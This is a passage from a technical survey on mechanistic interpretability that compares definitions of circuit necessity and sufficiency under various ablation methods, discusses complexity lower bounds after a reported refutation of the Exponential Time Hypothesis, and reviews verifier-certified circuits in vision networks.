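With a monotone test, every sufficient circuit must hit all the blocking sets found so far. So no sufficient circuit can be smaller than the current hitting set, even if the search stops early. If a greedy search has already found a sufficient circuit of that size, no smaller one exists.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

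The results above depend on unproved conjectures, and researchers recently refuted a related one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three variables. It stated that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as a polynomial factor multiplied by

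2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The ratio of this exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, which contradicts the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

P versus NP is still open, so the NP-hardness results matter as much as before. The new running time is far from polynomial and doesn't help at ordinary problem sizes. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 144 variables is about 153, so the algorithm would be slower than trying all 2¹⁴⁴ assignments. Translating another NP problem into 3-SAT can also add so many variables that the saving disappears. Computational Complexity gives the travelling salesman problem as an example, and the same thing could happen when translating a circuit search.

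The refutation of ETH removes an important source of support for the W[1]-hardness results, because ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains the connection through the class M[1], which is contained in W[1]. A version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], and the new algorithms refute that version too, so FPT and M[1] are equal. But W[1] may be larger than M[1], in which case it still differs from FPT.

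So FPT versus W[1] remains open, and the refutation of ETH doesn't show that the two are equal. Molter assumes FPT ≠ W[1] to recover lower bounds that used to depend on ETH. A more specific conjecture about cliques in k × k grids also implies FPT ≠ W[1], and the new algorithms aren't known to refute that conjecture. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which comes closer to the clique problem, gives a faster way to find k mutually connected points in a hypergraph, where one connection can join more than two points. However, its running time is O(n^((1 − ε)k)) for a fixed ε > 0, so the exponent of n still grows with k and the algorithm isn't FPT.

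A proof that FPT equals W[1] might have little practical benefit for circuit discovery. The definition of FPT puts no limit on how fast f(k) grows, so f(k) could be astronomical for a circuit of 26 heads.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which can replace ETH for estimating how much time a search needs. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1 − ε))) time for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. Many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under the hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

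Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, finding the largest clique among n points takes more than 2^(n^(1 − ε)) time in the worst case. The clique network has one neuron for each point and each line, so its size N is at most about n². Finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a network of N neurons must therefore take more than 2^(N^(1/2 − ε)) time in the worst case. This bound is much stronger than showing that the search can't be done in polynomial time.

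### Certifying a circuit over a continuous range

The global problem requires finding a circuit and showing that it works on every input in question, which testing a sample can't do. Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a "siamese" encoding.

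A verifier can certify a circuit over a range of inputs by comparing two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same input, but in one of them every component outside the circuit is fixed at a constant value, such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the range makes the two copies' logits differ by more than a tolerance δ. Such a proof covers every input in the range, including those that nobody has tested.

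To certify it over a range of replacement values, they give the halves different inputs. The circuit receives a fixed input x, and the full network receives any input z from the range. The complement's activations from the full network then replace those in the circuit's copy. A proof shows that, for every z, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's normal output on x. This is resample ablation with every input in the range as a possible source.

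A continuous version of the example network shows what the second proof adds. Suppose prompts vary in strength from 0 to 1, P and Q both output the strength, and K always outputs 1. If Q and K are resampled from a prompt of strength 0, the circuit {P} gives the correct sum on every prompt. But if they are resampled from a prompt of strength z, the sum on a prompt of strength 0 becomes z + 1 instead of 1. The verifier would therefore reject {P} for any δ below 1, but it would accept {P, Q} because K has the same value on every prompt.

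### Sampled and certified circuits in vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image networks for four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the others. They ran the same greedy search twice on each network, once testing circuits on sampled inputs and once requiring a proof.

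The next table covers ranges of inputs around the original images and uses zero ablation. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the range. Sizes and times are averages per circuit.

| Dataset | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
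| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, because the search kept only changes that it could prove safe. The comparison with sampled circuits is more informative, since most of those fail and the certified circuits need only 1 to 3 more components on average. The certified searches took longer than the sampled ones, which finished in less than half a second.

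Results were similar for ranges of replacement values. Here the ordinary searches used a single value, either zero or a mean, for each ablated component, and Hadad and colleagues then tested the resulting circuits over the whole range.

| Dataset | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
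| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller than the others, so a stricter test doesn't always require more components. Neither zero nor mean ablation was consistently more reliable. Up to 63% of their circuits held throughout the range, so they were less fragile than the paper's introduction suggests with its claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits.

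Another experiment required both kinds of proof at once and compared the search methods. Binary search finished first but returned larger circuits, greedy search found smaller ones, and the hitting-set search was slowest. Hadad and colleagues also looked for blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower bound on circuit size. No circuit was smaller than this bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. A match proves that a circuit is the smallest only if the test is monotone, and layered networks don't strictly meet the conditions that guarantee this. Finding no circuit below the bound is what one would expect if the test were monotone, but it doesn't prove that the test is.

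Language models are much larger than these image networks. The circuits in the tables average between 5 and 66 components, while GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. A greedy pass over those neurons would need a proof for each one, and each proof would involve a much bigger network. Verifiers can give exact answers for networks built from piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU. Attention uses operations that aren't piecewise linear, so a verifier generally has to rely on bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

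Choosing a useful range of inputs is also harder for text. A slightly brighter photograph is still a plausible photograph, but a word's embedding usually stops corresponding to any word when it is changed slightly. A certificate for a small region around one prompt's embeddings would cover infinitely many inputs that nobody can type, and might not cover the same sentence with a different name.

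## When do the definitions agree?

Several of the definitions describe the same experiment, and others agree whenever the network or the test meets a condition that a researcher can check. To compare them, we use the same ablation method, set of inputs and pass mark throughout. M is the full network, and M \ S is the complement of a set S.

### Necessity of a set and sufficiency of its complement

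A set S is necessary exactly when its complement, M \ S, is not sufficient in isolation. This is because the same experiment tests both claims. The experimenter ablates S, leaves M \ S working, and checks whether the network still produces the behaviour. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that ablating 20 connections broke the behaviour, so all the other connections together are not sufficient.

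Whether S itself is sufficient depends on a different run, so there are four possible results.

| Network with only S working | Network with S ablated | Verdict on S |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Sufficient and necessary |
| Passes | Passes | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Fails | Fails | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Fails | Passes | Neither |

Barez and colleagues write that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve, partly because networks have redundant pathways. This is true of small sets. Under a monotone test, if two sufficient circuits share no components, neither is necessary. But a set that includes all the redundant pathways can be both necessary and sufficient, as {P, Q} is under resample ablation.

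Having both properties doesn't make a circuit unique. Under zero ablation, {P, K} is sufficient and necessary, and so is {Q, K}.

The equivalence requires a single pass mark. If a researcher counts a score above 90% as survival and one below 10% as failure, a run that scores 50% with S removed shows neither that S is necessary nor that its complement is sufficient. The two claims must also cover the same inputs in the same way. If a circuit has to work on every prompt to count as sufficient, one failure makes its complement necessary. In the network with the patchy Q, {Q, K} is not sufficient for all target prompts, but P is necessary on only 30%.

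*LAWFUL* (2026) uses the same relation in experiments that perturb a model's input. A set of components is sufficient if passing the perturbation through that set alone reproduces the model's full response, and necessary if passing it through all the other components does not. Necessity again means that the complement fails, but here it fails to restore the response, whereas in the earlier definition it fails to sustain the response in isolation. The two versions of necessity can therefore disagree, as they do for the head in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

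### Ablating a component and finding it in every circuit

If a component v belongs to every sufficient circuit, ablating v breaks the behaviour, whatever the test. The converse requires a monotone test, under which the network without v always passes if it still contains a sufficient circuit. Both results are single-component cases of Hadad and colleagues' lemma on blocking sets.

Adolfi and colleagues separately define sets whose removal changes the output and sets that share a member with every sufficient circuit. By the lemma, these are the same sets under a monotone test on one input.

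Without monotonicity, ablation can make a component look indispensable when it isn't. In {A, −1, +1}, removing +1 breaks the network although {A} is sufficient. Hadad and colleagues construct networks in which this happens to any number of components. One unit outputs x, and the rest form m pairs in which both units output ReLU(x). The network adds the output of one unit in each pair and subtracts the other. For inputs from 0 to 1, the total is x, and removing any single unit makes it wrong. With m = 50, all 101 units look indispensable. Yet none is in every sufficient circuit, because the first unit is sufficient alone, and so is any of the 50 ReLU units whose output is added.

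### Sufficiency in isolation and sufficiency to restore

The isolation and restoration tests of sufficiency give the same result if the experimenter ablates components by copying their activations from the matching corrupted prompt, and if no connection runs between S and its complement in either direction. In the isolation test, the complement has its corrupted values, and S takes its normal target values because its members receive only the target prompt and one another's outputs. In the restoration test, S has its target values, and the complement takes its normal corrupted values because it receives nothing from S. The output therefore receives the same activations in both tests. P, Q and K have no connections to one another because each reads only the prompt. Most circuits in a transformer are connected to their complements, because later layers read what earlier layers have added to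 the residual stream.

When there are such connections, a set can pass either test and fail the other.

| Direction of the connection | Passes only the restoration test | Passes only the isolation test |
|---|---|---|
| From the complement into S | The "Nobel" neuron | The silent backup R |
| From S into the complement | The embeddings | A head with an eraser |

The neuron needs clean inputs that it doesn't get in isolation, R has no activation to restore because it is inactive on ordinary target prompts, and the embeddings need the later layers to do the computation.

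Suppose that a head H and another component O each output 1 on target prompts and 0 on corrupted prompts. A later component, the eraser, outputs −H, and the network answers "yes" if the three outputs sum to at least 1. On a target prompt, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the network answers "yes". H in isolation also produces a "yes", because the eraser is held at its corrupted value of 0. But when H is restored on a corrupted prompt, the eraser outputs −1, so the sum is 0 and the answer stays "no".

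### Interchange accuracy and patching

Suppose an algorithm has one internal variable, T, and answers "yes" exactly when T is true. If the set aligned with T has an interchange accuracy of 100%, that set as a whole passes both noising and denoising. When the base is a target prompt and the source is a corrupted prompt, the algorithm answers "no" after the exchange, so the network must too. This is a noising experiment that breaks the behaviour. Swapping the base and the source gives a denoising experiment that restores it.

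The converse holds if there is only one prompt of each kind, because the remaining exchanges copy activations into an identical run. It can fail when there are several target prompts. Suppose that U and W each output 1 on one target prompt, 2 on another and 0 on corrupted prompts, and that the network answers "yes" if U isn't 0 and W is either 0 or equal to U. U passes every noising and denoising test, but copying it from one target prompt to the other makes it differ from W and changes the answer to "no".

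A perfect score doesn't imply that each member of the set is needed. {P, Q} scores 100%, although the network works without either detector. A perfect score also doesn't imply that the set is sufficient in isolation, since the "Nobel" neuron passes both patching tests but doesn't respond without the head.

Imperfect scores are ambiguous too. P scores 75% because it fails the noising test. If the network needed both P and Q, P would still score 75%, but it would fail the denoising test instead. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a component has a duplicate or needs another component to work alongside it.

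Patching in both directions can distinguish these cases if the experimenter tests each component from a fresh run, but a greedy search may fail to. Chen and colleagues describe a denoising search on an AND gate with inputs A₁ and A₂. Restoring A₁ changes nothing, so the search labels it irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring A₂ then restores the gate's output, so the search finds only A₂. A noising search makes the corresponding mistake on an OR gate.

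### Verdicts on the example network

The next table applies the definitions to P, Q, K and the pair {P, Q}. Except where noted, the ablation tests use equal numbers of target and corrupted prompts, and resampled values come from a corrupted prompt. The causal definitions concern the "yes" on a target prompt and allow each component to be 0 or 1.

| Definition | P (same for Q) | K | {P, Q} |
|---|---|---|---|
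| Necessary: zero ablation | no | yes | yes |
| Necessary: mean ablation | yes | no | yes |
| Necessary: mean ablation, target prompts only | no | no | no |
| Necessary: resample or optimal ablation | no | no | yes |
| Sufficient in isolation: zero ablation | no | no | no |
| Sufficient in isolation: mean ablation | no | no | yes |
| Sufficient in isolation: mean ablation, target prompts only | yes | yes | yes |
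| Sufficient in isolation: resample or optimal ablation | yes | no | yes |
| Sufficient to restore | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of necessity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| But-for cause | no | yes | yes |
| NESS cause | yes | yes | single conditions only |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl cause | part of a cause | yes | yes |
| Interchange accuracy | 75% | 50% | 100% |
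| Causal scrubbing accuracy, if only this set matters | 75% | 50% | 100% |

K and {P, Q} are complements, so under each ablation method, one is necessary exactly when the other is not sufficient in isolation. The necessity rows also show which sets are blocking sets, because all these tests are monotone.

Each disagreement comes from an assumption:

- **K is necessary or irrelevant.** This depends on whether K may take the value 0. The same assumption explains why {P, Q} isn't sufficient under zero ablation, which removes K too.
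- **P is necessary only under mean ablation.** The verdict assumes that the test includes corrupted prompts and that at least 40% of the reference dataset consists of target prompts.
- **P is a cause under NESS but not under the but-for test.** The but-for test leaves Q in place, NESS considers the set {P, K} without Q, and the modified definition changes both detectors together.
- **P is sufficient but has an interchange accuracy of only 75%.** Sufficiency requires only that P can produce the right answer. Interchange accuracy also requires that nothing else preserve the old answer when P changes.

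Gao and colleagues describe a real case that resembles K. In one of their tasks, the two prompts in each pair contain the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Patching within a pair misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token, even though the task requires that part. Mean ablation over the whole dataset can detect it because the name varies across the dataset.

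NESS and the modified definition select the same components here. They also do so whenever the test is monotone and every component takes only the prompt as input, is active on it, and can be either 0 or 1. Under these conditions, freezing components makes no difference, so the causes under the modified definition are the minimal blocking sets. The NESS causes are the members of minimal sufficient circuits. By the duality between circuits and blocking sets, a component belongs to some minimal blocking set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient circuit.

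### The relations in "Bigram Subnetworks"

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. They set the other weights to zero, except those in the embeddings and normalisation layers. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave predictions that correlated at 0.959 with those of a simple model based on pairs of adjacent words.

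Chang and Bergen compare several definitions in their appendix. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the network. A circuit is complete if it contains every relevant parameter, and minimal if it contains no others. They state that completeness implies sufficiency and necessity, and that minimality is independent of both.

Completeness implies sufficiency. No parameter outside a complete circuit is relevant, so removing those parameters from the full network one at a time never changes the behaviour. The circuit that remains therefore behaves like the full network.

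For necessity, the same argument shows only that the network without the circuit behaves like a fully ablated network. The circuit is therefore necessary only if the fully ablated network lacks the behaviour. The example network is a counterexample under mean ablation on target prompts. Every subset of components gives "yes", so no component is relevant and the empty circuit is complete, but ablating it changes nothing, so it is not necessary. Chang and Bergen's remark that a full model is always necessary for its own behaviour depends on the same missing assumption, that the fully ablated network lacks the behaviour.

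The assumption matters for their own models. With only the embeddings and normalisation layers left, Pythia 1B's predictions still correlate at 0.628 with the word-pair model's, compared with 0.632 for the full network. A sufficiency score should therefore be compared with 0.628 rather than zero.

The converse of their claim is also false. Under zero ablation, {P, K} is both sufficient and necessary, but it isn't complete, because Q matters once P is removed. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their subnetworks may be incomplete for this reason.

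Their phrase "necessary and sufficient" also covers two different behaviours, since the subnetworks are sufficient for word-pair predictions but necessary for the model's ordinary predictions. The evidence for necessity is stronger. Removing a subnetwork did about as much damage as removing one optimised to preserve the full model's performance, while removing a random one of the same size had almost no effect. The sufficiency result is less specific to the trained layers, because the search also found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986 in a version of Pythia 1B with random layers and trained embeddings.

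Chang and Bergen propose testing sufficiency by adding a circuit to a small network whose behaviour researchers already understand, instead of to an empty one. This would help with components like K. If {K} is the starting network, P and Q are each sufficient under zero ablation, as they are under resampling.

### Patching every component and ablating every component

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs a network in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one doesn't. Each of n components contributes −0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the target prompt. An added constant makes the total on the corrupted prompt −1, and the answer is "yes" when the total is positive. Patching one component on the corrupted prompt replaces its −0.5 with 1, so the total rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to "yes". Zero-ablating one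 only removes its −0.5, so the total rises to −0.5 and the answer stays "no".

The same numbers produce the disagreement with only one component, which can't be redundant, though the paper assumes at least two and attributes the disagreement to redundancy. The disagreement arises because patching tests whether the component can produce a "yes", while ablation tests whether it maintains the "no". If the experimenter ablates the single component on the target prompt instead, the total falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the component is necessary for the "yes". With two or more components, the "yes" survives the loss of any one, so redundancy is then the correct explanation.

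The paper also proves that two kinds of ablation always agree. An experimenter can remove a direction from one component's output by editing its weights, or leave the weights alone and replace the output with the corresponding value. Both methods give every part of the network the same values.

### Causal abstraction, causal scrubbing and axioms

Geiger and colleagues express activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in terms of causal abstraction. These methods can still disagree about an explanation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that causal abstraction maps activations to the algorithm's variables but has no separate map back, while causal scrubbing has a form of the map back but no map from activations to variables.

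Three explanations of the example network show where these tests differ from Palumbo and colleagues' four axioms.

| Explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Four axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone records whether the target is present | 75% | 75% | Hold |
| P and Q each record the target, and the answer is "yes" only if both do | 50% for either detector | 100% | Hold |
| {P, Q} records the target, and K records whether the prompt starts with a vowel, which doesn't affect the answer | 100% | 100% | Fail |

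The last explanation supports Palumbo and colleagues' objection that tests based on the output can miss wrong intermediate steps. K always outputs 1, so it can't record anything about the first letter. Exchanging or resampling K never changes the answer, as the explanation predicts, so the explanation passes both output-based tests. It fails both the axioms and the full definition of causal abstraction, because they require a map that reads the first letter from the network's activations, and no such map exists.

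The axioms have the opposite weakness. The second explanation satisfies them even though it says the network computes an AND, when the network actually computes an OR and answers "yes" if either detector is active. The axioms miss this error because P and Q always agree on ordinary prompts, and a map that reconstructs activations from the explanation's features keeps them in agreement. Causal scrubbing misses it for a similar reason, since it replaces each detector's activation only with one from a prompt on which that detector's variable has the same value. An interchange intervention on P alone reveals the error by making the detectors disagree.
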